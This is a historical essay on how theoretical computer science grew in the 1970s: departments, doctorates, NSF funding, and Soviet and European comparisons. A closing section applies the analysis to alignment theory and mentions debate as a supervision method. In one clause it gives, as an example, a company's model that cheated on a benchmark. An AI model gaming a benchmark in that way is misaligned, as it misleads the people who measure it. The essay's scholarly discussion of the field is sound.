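Berkeley's mathematics department voted in 1970 to refuse Cook tenure, and he told Frana that he did not know what evidence its members had seen. Cook also had an appointment in the university's computer centre, but at first he had no connection with the computer science department, which was just starting. Berkeley had a strong group of logicians, and he thought they had some interest in his work, but not enough.

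Berkeley's computer scientists wanted to keep him but could not persuade the mathematicians. Karp said this was "to our everlasting shame", according to a BBVA Foundation profile. The computer scientists may have been poorly placed to offer him a post themselves, since they were a small group in a divided university.

Cook preferred Toronto to Yale partly because he liked the city better, and partly because Yale's programme was just beginning while Hull had already made several good appointments at Toronto. Toronto hired him as an associate professor and gave him tenure about a year later. He held a joint appointment in mathematics for a year or two, then moved entirely to computer science. He thought that the mathematicians there didn't fully appreciate his work either, but that they felt the subject was on the rise and they ought to be involved.

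By his own account, Cook had been thinking about complexity at Berkeley, but the specific idea of NP-completeness came to him only just before he gave his 1971 paper. The work behind the theorem went back to Harvard, and he could probably have completed it at Yale, so the theorem can't be credited to Toronto. Toronto did give him a secure job and a colleague, Borodin, who worked on the same subject. If there had been no computer science departments to apply to, Cook would have had to persuade another group of mathematicians to hire him, or follow Cobham into industry.

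His case shows that a good complexity theorist could fail by the standards of a leading mathematics department and succeed by those of computer science, but not how often this happened. Historians know about the vote because he later became famous. They are much less likely to hear of a theorist whom mathematicians turned down and nobody else hired, or of one who got tenure in mathematics without trouble. Counting these people would require the tenure records of many departments.

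### The end of growth in doctorates

The number of doctorates grew fastest before NP-completeness was known, rising from 36 in 1968 to 128 in 1971, an average of 53 per cent a year. Growth then averaged 14 per cent a year until 1976, when the number reached 244. It fell to 196 in 1978 and recovered only to 218 by 1980. The slowdown was less sudden in absolute terms, because the increase of 39 in 1972 was almost as large as the record increase of 43 in 1970.

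The NSF took its figures up to 1978 from the Completions Survey, which collects data on degrees from universities, and its later ones from the Survey of Earned Doctorates, which did not separate computer science from mathematics until 1978. This change of source did not cause the plateau, since the whole fall from 1976 to 1978 appears in the Completions Survey figures. *Computing the Future* also gives a 1980 count of 240, almost the same as in 1976, from the National Center for Education Statistics, which runs the Completions Survey.

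Doctoral training takes so long that the number of doctorates awarded in a year reflects decisions made years earlier. *Computing the Future* reports that computer scientists who received doctorates in 1980 had spent six years as registered students since their first degrees. At that pace, those who finished in 1971 had started in about 1965, when the first departments were opening, and most of those who finished in the peak year of 1976 had started before Cook's theorem. Students who chose graduate school after reading Karp's 1972 paper would mostly have finished in 1978 or later. Papadimitriou, one of the first to benefit from the paper, started his doctorate a few months after it came out and told Karp that he had never had trouble finding a thesis topic.

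NP-completeness therefore came too late to cause the rapid growth in doctorates, and computer science as a whole did not grow when the first students NP-completeness could have attracted were graduating. This is strong evidence that new departments, and the jobs they promised, increased the number of computer scientists among whom the idea spread. It is weaker evidence about theory, which could have grown by taking a larger share of a fixed number of students.

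Submissions to STOC suggest that new posts may have drawn people into theory. They rose by 38 per cent in 1978, when fewer people received doctorates in computer science than in any of the previous five years. Students who had started in 1972 would have been finishing their theses and looking for places to publish at about that time. One year's submissions are not conclusive, since established theorists could have written the extra papers. But if new theorists wrote many of them, they were entering the job market just as undergraduate numbers were again starting to grow faster than the supply of teachers.

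## Research money: did the National Science Foundation lead or follow?

Universities paid theorists' salaries during the teaching year, and a research grant could cover summer salary, a doctoral student and travel to FOCS. In the United States, most grants for theory came from the NSF. Its officers may have led the field's growth by funding theory before there were many theorists, which drew people in, or they may have followed it, increasing grants after theorists had become more numerous for other reasons.

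### From mathematics to computing

According to the National Research Council, the National Science Foundation (NSF) began supporting theoretical computer science soon after its founding in 1950, at first through its mathematics division. Theorists therefore competed with mathematicians for grants. As late as 1971, the NSF sorted its mathematics grants into algebra and topology, applied mathematics and statistics, and a third group that combined analysis, geometry and foundations (National Science Foundation 1972). Foundations, meaning mathematical logic, was probably the closest of these fields to complexity theory.

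The National Science Foundation spent its computing money mainly on machines. Adrion recalled that in the 1950s and 1960s it bought computers for campuses across the country. Its annual report for fiscal year 1967 listed its computer science programme under support for institutions, next to grants for graduate facilities, but listed mathematics under research.

The NSF then created an Office of Computing Activities on 1 July 1967, according to its annual report for fiscal year 1968. Its staff list for the following year names Glenn Ingram as the office's acting head, and *Computing Activities in Education and Research*, a chapter of its report for fiscal year 1970, also dates the office to 1967. The National Research Council dates it to 1970. The later date may come from a reorganisation in October 1969, during fiscal year 1970, when the NSF moved the previously independent office into a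 new directorate.

Theory had little to do with the decision to create the office. In February 1967 President Lyndon Johnson told Congress that computers held promise for American classrooms and directed the NSF to start an experimental programme on their use in education. In its first year the office committed $22 million to 173 grants and contracts, many of which helped colleges and schools obtain computing services. Only 21 of the grants funded computer science research and the training of advanced graduate students. The NSF also helped four universities develop academic programmes in computer science, because it considered the shortage of qualified teachers one of the most critical problems in computing.

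Theory nevertheless gained an early place in the office. Adrion, who had gone through the agency's old records, told Aspray that theory was the NSF's first real research programme in computing, and that in about 1968 it was the only one. He was unsure when it began. By fiscal year 1970 the agency was reporting grants to universities for work on the theoretical foundations of computing. The next year it divided the office into three sections, for computer science and engineering, education, and applications in research. The computer science and engineering section had a separate award category for theoretical computer science.

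Money for theory was available before NP-completeness was known. The NSF's computer science and engineering section awarded $4.5 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 1971. Cook presented his theorem in May of that year, so almost all of the money must have gone to projects proposed earlier. But NSF officers may still have been responding to older ideas, such as automata theory or Hartmanis and Stearns's complexity classes.

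### Theory's budget in 1973 and 1996

The NSF had supported nearly 400 theory projects by 1980, according to the National Research Council. The council gives theory's budget for only two years, 1973 and 1996. The implied totals in the table are theory's budget in each year divided by its share of computing research.

| | 1973 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| NSF spending on theory | Under $2 million | $6.9 million |
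| The same in 1996 dollars | $6.1 million | $6.9 million |
| Theory's share of NSF computing research | 20% | 7% |
| Implied total for computing research | Under $10 million | About $99 million |
| The same in 1996 dollars | About $31 million | About $99 million |

Even the higher share in 1973 paid for a fairly small programme. In 1971 the average NSF grant in mathematics, another subject that rarely needs a laboratory, was about $24,000, so $2 million would have paid for about 80 grants of that size. In fiscal year 1970 the agency gave Bucknell University $395,000 towards a new computer system, as much as 16 average mathematics grants.

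After inflation, the NSF's spending on computing research more than tripled between 1973 and 1996, an average rise of about 5 per cent a year. Theory's budget rose by 13 per cent, or about half a per cent a year. The NSF gave about 99 per cent of the increase to other branches of computing. If theory had kept its 1973 share of one fifth, it would have received nearly $20 million in 1996.

A nearly constant budget had to support more theorists. If their number only doubled between 1973 and 1996, real funding per theorist fell by 43 per cent. Adrion said in 1990 that there were many more theorists than before and that a much smaller proportion of proposals succeeded. Someone else must have paid for much of the field's later growth, most likely the universities that employed theorists as teachers.

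The figure of 13 per cent may, however, understate what complexity theorists gained, because the theory programme did not cover the same subjects in both years. When Adrion took over in 1976, the programme also funded work on the semantics of programming languages, automatic theorem proving, machine learning and numerical computing. The NSF later moved these subjects to other programmes. If the National Research Council's figures follow the programme's boundaries, the 1973 budget covers a much wider range of subjects than the 1996 one. If half of the 1973 money went to subjects that had left by 1996, for example, real spending on the remaining subjects would have risen by 126 per cent.

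Figures for two widely separated years also don't show what happened between them. Theory's budget could have risen well above its 1973 level in the late 1970s and then fallen back.

### The missing years

The National Research Council's funding figures begin two years after Cook's theorem, too late to show whether the money or the theorists came first. Annual figures for theory from 1967 to 1973 would come much closer to answering that question.

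If the NSF led, its budget for theory should have risen before the number of applicants did, and many of the grants should have gone to people new to theory. If it followed, proposals should have increased first, a smaller proportion of them should have succeeded, and the budget should have caught up a year or two later. If the budget stayed flat while the field grew, the NSF neither led nor followed, and the growth depended on other sources of money.

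We can't tell from the known totals whether the National Science Foundation led or followed, because it kept changing its funding categories. The 1973 total of just under $10 million may cover only the computer science and engineering section, which awarded $4.5 million in 1971. If so, spending roughly doubled in the two years after Cook's theorem. But the 1973 total may also include computer applications in research, which received another $4.5 million in 1971, in which case spending hardly grew.

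A historian could fill much of this gap from published records. The National Science Foundation (1973) listed its awards for fiscal year 1972 by state and university, with the investigator's name, the project's title and the amount. Computer science and engineering takes up about two pages of that list. The National Science Foundation's *Summary of awards, fiscal year 1973* (1974) gives 35 pages to its Division of Computer Research. Sorting the project titles by subject would show how much money went to complexity, automata and semantics in each year.

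Theorists must have written most of the proposals behind the 1972 awards before they knew about Karp's March 1972 list of NP-complete problems. If NP-completeness changed what the NSF paid for, the change should first appear in the 1973 awards. Neither year's list of awards includes rejected proposals, though, and a historian would need those to tell whether the budget was ahead of demand or behind it.

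### How the agency chose projects

In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with John R. Lehmann* (1990), Lehmann, who joined the NSF in 1963, explained how the agency made grants. He worked in engineering and later in a division concerned with computer hardware, so he was describing the agency's general practice, not the theory programme. Researchers sent in proposals on subjects they chose themselves. The programme director asked outside experts to review each one, then used their reviews to evaluate it and recommend whether to fund it. In the early years the agency relied on the director's professional judgement and asked for very little written justification. Lehmann said that it had demanded steadily more justification since the early 1970s, mainly because a larger budget attracted more attention from Congress and the public.

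Outside reviews left the director with many close decisions. Lehmann sorted proposals into those he had to fund, those he should not fund and those he would fund if possible, and the last group was often large. Suppose 100 proposals arrive, with 25 in the first group, 35 in the second and 40 in the third. If there is money for 46, about the success rate for NSF research proposals in 1971, the director can fund the first group and choose 21 of the 40 in the third. Lehmann said that quality came first, but that he also considered factors such as geography and the balance between large and small institutions. Between two equally good proposals, he usually chose the one from a newcomer.

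University researchers on loan to the agency for a few years often made these choices. Curtis recruited Adrion from Oregon State University in 1976. By then Adrion's interest had shifted from theory to software engineering, and as he remembered it, the formal offer was to direct the software engineering programme. He and Curtis decided he would instead run the theory programme, the field's main source of grants.

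Most awards went to single investigators, and the usual theory grant was too small to build a research group. University overheads also took more than a fifth of the average NSF research grant in 1971. Students could apply to the NSF for their own support, which theory's budget does not include. In fiscal year 1968 the agency awarded 2,963 fellowships and paid for 6,621 graduate trainees across all the sciences. In fiscal year 1971 it awarded no new traineeships, saying that the need for them had declined. Theory students then had one fewer source of support, at a time when work by Cook and Karp was giving them more problems to study.

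### Did programme directors steer?

Adrion's claim that programme managers did not choose theorists' topics before he left in 1978 fits the NSF's official policy. In the agency's report for fiscal year 1971, its director, William McElroy, wrote that fundamental science did best when "scientific interest and opportunity" guided it. He called the extra money the agency was giving some disciplines "fine tuning".

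A programme director could influence a field without meaning to direct it. According to Lehmann, directors could reserve money for a subject and let researchers know, hold a small workshop on promising directions, or encourage someone who telephoned with an idea. They also chose the reviewers. Adrion may have seen his decisions as neutral because they matched what most theorists already wanted. The policy Keenan described, of encouraging some theory in every computing proposal, seems to have steered computer scientists towards theory while leaving theorists fairly free to choose their topics.

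Lehmann thought that any one director had limited influence, and that a newcomer who stayed for a year was unlikely to change the direction of research in that time but could start a change that took effect later.

According to Adrion, each new director after 1978 changed the programme's philosophy. The next director, George Davida, worked on cryptography. He favoured applications and moved numerical computing to another programme. Some theorists had been studying how many steps numerical problems require, work that overlapped with papers at FOCS and STOC. After the move, these theorists had to compete with specialists in optimisation and traditional numerical analysis, and Adrion said that they "sort of got lost".

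Davida's successor returned to the core of theory and dropped much of the work he had started in databases, operating systems and computer architecture. Curtis spent a long time pressing the managers of other programmes to take over this work, but they were reluctant because they preferred experiments. Davida's successor also believed in giving small grants to as many people as possible. Adrion put the success rate for proposals at about 80 per cent in the year she ran the programme, but her grants paid for almost no graduate students.

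The next director did nearly the opposite, giving larger grants to groups he thought strong enough to use them, such as those at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Berkeley and Yale, so that they could hire postdoctoral researchers and two or three students. A theorist who studied databases could thus gain support under one director and lose it under the next, even if the quality of their work had not changed. By 1990, Adrion said, money was so short that directors had almost no discretion left. They could choose whether to give Karp $150,000 or $140,000, but they could not build up a new subject.

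These changes came too late to explain complexity theory's rise in the early 1970s. But they make it more plausible that earlier directors' preferences had some effect, since those directors had more money to distribute and less need to justify their decisions in writing. Working out how much they favoured complexity would again require examining the awards from 1967 to 1973.

### Was the NSF the only source?

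Adrion thought the changes of director mattered so much because the NSF was "really the only source of funding for theoretical computer science". In 1990 he could name only one other place where a theorist of the FOCS and STOC kind could apply, a National Security Agency programme that focused mainly on number theory.

Companies had paid for some of theory's most important earlier work. Rabin and Scott produced their 1959 paper on finite automata at IBM, Hartmanis and Stearns defined complexity classes at General Electric, and Garey and Johnson wrote their guide to NP-completeness at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. According to the National Research Council, some large corporate laboratories let researchers pursue theory in the background while they produced results of direct use to the company. Shannon apparently worked on information theory for a decade before making it public. Managers also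 supported writing books, because it brought prestige, attracted job candidates and built expertise the company needed.

A company could stop paying for such work whenever it no longer saw a benefit, and it paid its own employees rather than university students. General Electric paid for the founding ideas in Hartmanis's research on complexity, but he needed another sponsor once he left for Cornell. The NSF supported his research there while he trained the next generation of theorists.

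Cook was in Toronto when he published his theorem, so it also fell outside the NSF's usual territory. The National Research Council found that governments had supported all the major foreign contributions it examined and that foreign companies had supported none. Canadian public money probably helped pay for the result that did most to change the field. But Cook had done much of the earlier work at Harvard and Berkeley, so the American system deserves some of the credit.

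In American universities, the main exception to Adrion's claim was the Office of Naval Research (ONR), the US Navy's agency for funding science. Almost all the American academic work that the National Research Council examined acknowledged federal support, most notably from the NSF and ONR. Both agencies funded Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who devised the RSA encryption scheme at MIT. ONR also helped sponsor the 1972 IBM symposium. DARPA seldom funded theory directly, although some theoretical advances came out of its larger projects.

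Adrion's claim became more accurate as other agencies cut back. In fiscal year 1968 the Defense Department and NASA greatly reduced their support for university science. The NSF's share of federal money for basic research at universities rose to 26.5 per cent, the highest since records began in 1958. Three years later the NSF reported that part of the increase in its research grants only replaced support that other agencies had been forced to drop. If these cuts affected theory too, the NSF became more important to the field partly because other funders withdrew, and not only because its officers believed in theory.

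The National Research Council says more cautiously that the NSF funded the bulk of theoretical work, which fits the evidence better than "the only source". The distinction may have made little practical difference to an American university theorist working on complexity in the late 1970s.

Cryptography shows why a second funder can matter. Until the 1970s, government agencies, led by the NSA, did most of the research on codes and kept it secret. Martin Hellman of Stanford, who had been interested in the subject since early in the decade, eventually convinced the NSF to support research on it. In 1976 he and Whitfield Diffie proposed public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message using a published key but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it. Its security depends on a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse, so the proposal gave complexity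 theorists new questions.

The NSF followed the researchers in this case, since Hellman had to persuade it. But the National Research Council considers the NSF's support critical, because it let researchers develop and publish their ideas openly while the NSA was pressing for secrecy. Adrion recalled that several researchers, including Davida, received secrecy orders, which the government later lifted, and that the NSA tried to review technical reports before publication. The NSF then agreed to help the NSA set up an open research programme. If the NSA had been the only sponsor available from the beginning, Hellman might have had to choose between working without a grant and working in secret.

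### The proposed cuts of 2025

In May 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by 57 per cent, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, for fiscal year 2026. Congress instead gave the agency about $8.75 billion in January 2026. These sums cover all the sciences, so funding for theory could have risen or fallen within them.

The harm from such a cut depends on how much of a field's grant money comes from the NSF. If the agency had spread the proposed reduction evenly, a field that relied on it for 90 per cent of its grants would have lost about half of its grant money, while one that relied on it for 40 per cent would have lost less than a quarter.

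Theorists with permanent posts would have kept their university salaries in either case, but doctoral students would have been more exposed to funding cuts. In the tight year that Adrion described, the director kept most applicants funded by paying for almost no students. A similar response today would leave established theorists at work but make it harder for new people to enter the field.

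## Comparison cases: other countries and other branches of computing

NP-completeness, the new departments, the conferences and the grants all arrived within about ten years, so the effects of ideas and institutions are hard to separate using American evidence alone. Soviet theorists reached similar ideas under different institutions, and several other branches of American computing shared complexity theory's institutions but not its ideas.

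| | Ideas of complexity theory | Other theoretical ideas |
|---|---|---|
| American conferences, departments and grants | Complexity theory in the United States | Switching theory, formal languages and program verification in the United States |
| Other institutions | Levin and his colleagues in the Soviet Union | Formal languages and program semantics in Western Europe |

If ideas mainly drove the growth of theoretical computer science, the field should also have grown rapidly in the Soviet Union, and if institutions mainly drove it, the other branches of American computing should have grown too. The cases also differ in other ways, and theorists everywhere eventually read one another's papers, so no single comparison can settle which explanation is right.

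### The Soviet Union

In the Soviet Union, the institutes of the Academy of Sciences employed mathematicians who did not have to teach. In *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, Trakhtenbrot (1984) recalls from his time at the Academy's new centre near Novosibirsk that it organised a department of theoretical cybernetics in 1960. Theoretical cybernetics was the Soviet name for most of theoretical computer science. Weekly seminars served many of the purposes that conferences served in the United States. Slissenko, in *Leningrad/St. Petersburg (1961–1998)*, says that a seminar had no funds and received only a room from its host, yet people were eager to speak at the best ones because an invitation was a sign of recognition. He and a colleague persuaded Grigori Tseitin, an older logician, to lead a complexity seminar in Leningrad in March 1967, two years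 before the first STOC.

Levin presented his results in 1971 at two seminars in Moscow and one in Leningrad, but he could not build an academic career on them. V'yugin, who worked with Levin, writes in *Kolmogorov complexity in the USSR (1975–1982)* (2019) that the KGB and the Communist Party had kept Levin out of graduate school, although Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the country's leading mathematicians, supported him. Kolmogorov and others found him temporary posts. Levin wrote a thesis anyway, but a council in Novosibirsk rejected it in 1972 or 1973 despite favourable reports from Kolmogorov and the reviewers.

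Levin published those reports in *1971 dissertation of Leonid A. Levin*, along with an official reference from Moscow University that mentions his lack of wisdom in speaking against party decisions. In a Boston University interview, *Leonid Levin Chosen to Join Ranks of National Academy of Sciences*, he says he was also warned not to look for a teaching job, because he would be a bad influence on students' political loyalty. He could not supervise students in the Soviet Union, and gained the right to teach only after he emigrated in 1978.

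Other complexity theorists met opposition from inside mathematics. Sergei Yablonski, one of the founders of Soviet cybernetics, believed that the theory of algorithms had little to offer the study of complexity. During the 1960s he gained influential positions in the bodies that controlled mathematical research. Trakhtenbrot writes that his collaborator Barzdin waited many years for a doctorate because he did not share some of Yablonski's scientific preferences. *Boris A. Trakhtenbrot*, a list of Trakhtenbrot's students and publications, records that two colleagues acted as official supervisors of his students to protect the students' careers. The strong form of the institutions-first view holds that people in powerful posts favour their own kind of work. The Soviet evidence for this is clearer than any in the American record, but most of it comes from Trakhtenbrot, who was on one side of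 the dispute.

Soviet theorists also found it difficult to exchange results with other countries. Anyone who wanted to send a paper abroad needed a certificate that it contained nothing that could count as a discovery or an invention. V'yugin's superiors told him he would need 18 kinds of permission to attend a conference in Czechoslovakia. When Soviet researchers held a conference on complexity in March 1973, a year after Karp presented his list at IBM, the audience still knew nothing of Cook's and Karp's work, according to Trakhtenbrot. Albert Meyer later helped by mailing whole volumes of STOC and FOCS papers to Leningrad, where one member of the seminar could review a volume in one or two meetings.

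The Leningrad seminar was small, but its members were excellent. Slissenko recalls that Tseitin found many combinatorial problems to be equivalent in difficulty to satisfiability or to recognising tautologies, which is close to what Karp did in 1972. However, Tseitin disliked writing up proofs and published little. In 1973, as a third-year student, Dima Grigoriev produced results that are now well known, but they did not appear in print until 1976. Slissenko thought the seminar's main problem was a lack of young researchers, caused by its weak links with the university.

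Tseitin stopped attending in about 1973, after presenting a paper by Larry Stockmeyer and Meyer that contained ideas he had known for a long time. Grigoriev thought Tseitin had probably realised that the West was strong because of its "mass research", and that exceptional individuals like Tseitin would have no chance against it. Grigoriev was guessing at Tseitin's motives, but his explanation is close to the argument that a field needs enough people to work on one another's problems. Soviet theorists did not hold a national workshop on complexity until 1980.

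Algorithmic information theory, a field close to theoretical computer science, measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Kolmogorov was one of its founders. V'yugin writes that the number of Soviet researchers in the field fell significantly during the 1970s, while Levin was publishing papers that later became fundamental to it. V'yugin believes he was himself Levin's only Soviet collaborator on the subject. Interest revived in the early 1980s, after Kolmogorov gave a talk at a new seminar at Moscow University. Several good students of Kolmogorov and two colleagues took up the work.

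Levin's papers had been available in Soviet journals all along, so the subject seems to have stalled for several years because it lacked teachers and students, much as Ben-David and Collins found in French psychology. But Kolmogorov's fame may have done as much as the seminar to revive it.

The Soviet case cannot show which missing condition held complexity theory back, because political persecution, anti-Semitism, Yablonski's opposition and the brevity of Levin's paper all worked against it at once. Soviet work on NP-completeness was also no longer independent once the American papers arrived. The case does show that a few people with time to think could do important work without departments, grants or large conferences, although their ideas alone did not produce a large field. V'yugin sees some advantage in their position, since nobody pressed them to publish or write grant applications,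 and they could spend a long time on abstract problems.

### Western Europe

Western European theorists, who did not face these political obstacles, founded the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science (EATCS) and its conference, the International Colloquium on Automata, Languages and Programming (ICALP), in 1972. The first ICALP took place that July at a computing institute near Paris, according to IRIF's exhibition *50 Years of Theoretical Computer Science*. EATCS's *International Colloquium on Automata, Languages and Programming (ICALP)* lists the next meetings in Saarbrücken in 1974 and Edinburgh in 1976, and annual meetings from 1977.

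The French theorist Maurice Nivat did much of the organising. According to the short biography *Maurice Nivat*, he started the conference, helped found the association and became its first president. In 1973 he began a series of spring schools, and in 1975 he became the founding editor of the journal *Theoretical Computer Science*.

Western Europe gained an association, a conference, a school and a journal in about three years. This suggests that theory was growing on both sides of the Atlantic and did not need the National Science Foundation in particular. NP-completeness cannot have prompted the first ICALP, which met four months after Karp presented his list and must have been in preparation before that.

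European theorists seem to have favoured different subjects than the Americans did. The name ICALP refers to automata, languages and programming but not complexity. It has stayed the same, whereas the Americans dropped "automata" from their conference's name in 1975. EATCS lists Nivat, Mike Paterson, Arto Salomaa and Grzegorz Rozenberg as its first four presidents. Nivat worked on formal languages and the semantics of programs. Salomaa and Rozenberg, who between them held the office from 1979 to 1994, later edited a handbook of formal languages.

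This is what the strong form of the institutions-first view predicts, since different people were in charge and a different branch led. But a conference's name and a list of presidents are weak evidence of what researchers studied. Sorting the 1970s ICALP programmes by subject, as one can with STOC's, would be a much better test. Europe also had prominent complexity theorists, such as Schönhage and Volker Strassen.

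The American and European communities were never separate. Nivat gave a paper on formal languages at the second STOC in 1970, and Alfred Aho of Bell Laboratories was an invited speaker at ICALP in 1977. Europeans also had their own universities, state institutes and languages of publication. Their experience helps in judging whether the branches that lost ground in the United States had run out of ideas. It can't show how complexity theory would have fared without supporting institutions, because Europeans built institutions much like the American ones.

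### Branches that shared complexity theory's institutions

Switching theory was a topic at the older American conference before complexity was, and it lost its place there mainly because circuits became cheaper. This weakened the main practical reason for studying the subject, and conference committees could not reverse that. The early meetings also covered methods of detecting faults in circuits, Miller recalls, and those were still needed after parts became cheaper.

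Complexity theorists continued to study some of the theoretical questions. Claude Shannon had studied how many switches are enough to build any function of n true-or-false inputs. Trakhtenbrot gives the answer as 4 switches for two inputs, 8 for three and 13 for four. There are more than four billion functions of five inputs, and by 1984 nobody had found the answer for that case. For large n the number is close to 2ⁿ/n, a result that Shannon began and Oleg Lupanov completed in 1958.

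This formula gives the size of the worst case, but it does not help an engineer find the smallest circuit for a particular function. The obvious method is to try the possible circuits in order of size. In the early 1950s Yablonski conjectured that no method could avoid such a search, and in 1959 he announced a proof. Trakhtenbrot objected that the theorem did not address how fast an algorithm could run, and their argument led him and others towards a theory of computing time. In a count of papers by title, switching theory shrinks and complexity theory grows, partly because this question moved from the first field to the second.

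Formal language theory declined in the United States during the 1970s. Together with automata and parsing, it supplied nearly half of the papers at STOC in 1971, but the NSF's theory programme had little automata work left by 1976. The field seems to have kept a leading place in Europe, where it should also have faded if researchers had simply run out of good questions. This suggests that the American decline had something to do with who held the posts, or with where ambitious students expected to build their reputations.

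Automata theory was also more fruitful than its American decline suggests. In 1972 Meyer and Stockmeyer found the first natural examples of problems that a computer can always solve in principle but that provably require enormous computing resources. According to Trakhtenbrot's *From Logic to Theoretical Computer Science*, these problems came from automata theory and logic. Meyer and Stockmeyer were in effect using automata theory to do complexity theory, so some of the older subject's questions remained interesting as part of the newer one. Trakhtenbrot adds that by the late 1990s researchers were extending automata to systems that run in continuous time, and that this area had as many competing models and concepts as automata theory had in the 1950s. But a student choosing a thesis topic in 1975 could not have known about this later work, and might reasonably have preferred a subject with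 a famous open question.

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Robert Floyd, one of the field's founders, sat on the programme committee of the first STOC, so verification had an influential supporter from the start. Researchers in verification and semantics remained in American computing, but many of them left the institutions that complexity theorists used. Adrion told Aspray that semantics drifted into the NSF's programme for programming languages, and that research on automatic theorem proving moved between so many programmes that by 1990 he was not sure where it was. In 1973 the ACM started a separate conference on the principles of programming languages, where semantics researchers could meet language designers.

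Verification researchers had good reason to move, since they had more to discuss with programming language designers than with people studying the running time of graph algorithms. Each NP-completeness proof makes the next one easier, whereas proving one program correct may not help much with another. Verification therefore gave beginners fewer short, publishable results that others could build on. The ideas-first view would predict this of a branch that complexity theory overtook.

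Yet some leading complexity theorists found these subjects more attractive than NP-completeness. Trakhtenbrot reports that he and many other Soviet complexity researchers moved to what they called theoretical programming in the years after NP-completeness was discovered. Meyer made a similar move independently, and by 1984 he and Trakhtenbrot were working together.

These departures affect any measure of complexity theory's success. Suppose a conference accepts 40 papers, ten on complexity and ten on semantics. If the semantics papers go elsewhere and the organisers do not replace them, complexity's share rises from 25 to 33 per cent with no increase in complexity papers. Anyone comparing the branches would need to follow their researchers to other conferences and grant programmes. The branches also had different practical markets, and the three lost ground for somewhat different reasons.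 The comparison is strong evidence against the claim that an early hold on institutions guarantees later success, but it can't isolate the effect of NP-completeness.

### The weakness of experimental computing

Experimental computer scientists worked in the same departments as theorists but needed much more from those departments. In November 1978 the NSF sponsored a workshop in Washington on their problems, after asking every American computer science department that awarded doctorates for comments. *Rejuvenating experimental computer science*, by Bell, Galler and colleagues, presented the results in 1979 and became known as the Feldman report after its editor, Jerome Feldman. Three of the six co-authors worked for Digital Equipment Corporation, IBM and Bell Laboratories, so the complaint did not come only from academics who wanted money, but companies had their own interest in it because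 they hired the graduates.

The report warned that the decline of experimental work had already reduced innovation, and that much basic research in computing would stop unless universities revived such work on a large scale. The ACM's executive committee published a position paper on what it called a crisis, written as a letter to the NSF's director and other officials in the administration and Congress.

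In *What is Experimental Computer Science?* (1980), the ACM's president, Peter Denning, welcomed the promise of more money but thought equipment was only part of the problem. Reviewers often disagreed widely about the same software engineering proposal, so applicants were unsure how to improve it. Denning blamed this partly on confusion about what an experiment was. He thought building a system counted as one only if it tested a hypothesis. His example was Multics, a shared computer system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose designers wanted to find out whether such a system would make programmers more productive. He called assembling parts to see what happened "hacking", and feared that the new money would pay for more of it.

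Denning also quoted Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, who worried that weaker departments were experimenting with microprocessors and gaining familiarity with the technology but no cumulative knowledge. So by 1980 even a weak department could get some hardware, but many experimenters still lacked agreement on what counted as a good result. Theorists had that agreement whenever they could check a proof.

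The NSF responded with the Coordinated Experimental Research programme, which made the departmental equipment grants of the early 1980s. Adrion recalled that Curtis had been hearing complaints about facilities since 1972. The original plan was for up to about 30 centres, some built around a single large project of the kind MIT already had. The first round brought in about eight proposals, most hastily put together, and only the University of Washington's succeeded. That proposal included money for students and postdoctoral researchers to build an operating system.

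The second round drew 20 to 25 proposals, many of them very good. The NSF funded the proposals from Illinois, Cornell, Yale and Wisconsin, and persuaded the Defense Department's research agency to fund Berkeley's. Money was tight, so the NSF cut back on most things except equipment and support staff. Later applicants noticed what had succeeded and asked mainly for equipment. The programme had begun with plans for large research projects, but it became largely a way of equipping departments.

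Staff were as much of a problem as machines. Adrion said that a new MIT graduate would go to Stanford, Carnegie Mellon or industry, or stay at MIT, but would not go to Cornell, which had neither the facilities nor a network connection to friends at MIT. The NSF helped build CSNET, a network for computer science departments, to provide such connections, but Adrion remembered people at the University of Connecticut calling it a waste of money.

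Theory could have benefited from these shortages in two ways. If a department of twelve with four theorists lost three experimental researchers to industry and could not replace them, theorists would go from a third of the staff to four-ninths. Theory would have more influence there, but no more people. If the department gave the three vacant posts to theorists, it would have seven, and the field would have grown. The Feldman report is good evidence that experimental work was weak in the late 1970s, but it does not show how often departments filled such gaps with theorists.

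MIT and Stanford are evidence against the idea that theory depended on the shortage of computing equipment. They were two of the three universities that Adrion considered well equipped, and both had outstanding theorists, including Meyer at MIT and Floyd and Knuth at Stanford. But these were unusually strong departments that could afford both good machines and theorists, and a smaller department may have had to choose.

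Some theorists would not have changed subject whatever equipment they had. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who insisted on mathematical rigour in programming, recalls in *How experimental is computing science?* hearing, on a visit to Cornell, about the American movement to make computing an experimental science. He called it absurd, and Hartmanis nodded in emphatic agreement. Yet other theorists at Cornell asked the NSF for equipment to try experimental work, so opinion in the department must have been divided.

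It is hard to tell how much equipment contributed to Cornell's later success in experimental research, because theorists there already wanted to change and might have found another way to do so. Nationally, equipment did not solve the whole problem. In 1994 a National Academies volume still described experimental computer science as an "awkward fit" in universities.

The unsuccessful applicants would allow a fairer test. In the second round, 15 to 20 departments asked for equipment and did not get it, at least that year. A historian could compare the specialities of the people these departments hired over the next decade with those of the people hired by the four departments that won. If both groups began with similar proportions of theorists and the unsuccessful departments then hired more theorists, the lack of equipment probably did help theory to grow. However, the comparison would begin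 only in the early 1980s, when complexity theory was already an established field.

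## Which of these conditions alignment theory has and lacks

Alignment theorists use mathematics and conceptual argument to work out how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most alignment researchers run experiments on existing models instead. There is no sharp line between the two groups, so the size of alignment theory depends on where one draws it. The editors of The Alignment Journal, a refereed journal that began inviting papers in 2026, use a helpful test. They want the significance of a paper's claim to survive "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem about all systems trained in a certain way passes, but a report that one company's model cheated on a new benchmark does not, unless its authors draw a more general conclusion.

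By this test, alignment theory is a small subject. It has funding and is gaining places to publish, but it has few of the permanent posts and little of the doctoral training that theoretical computer science had in the 1970s.

### Questions in alignment theory

One problem is how a person can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. In a proposed method called debate, two AI systems defend different answers and a person picks the winner. The idea is that true claims should ultimately be easier to argue for than false ones, according to Arb Research's survey *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025).

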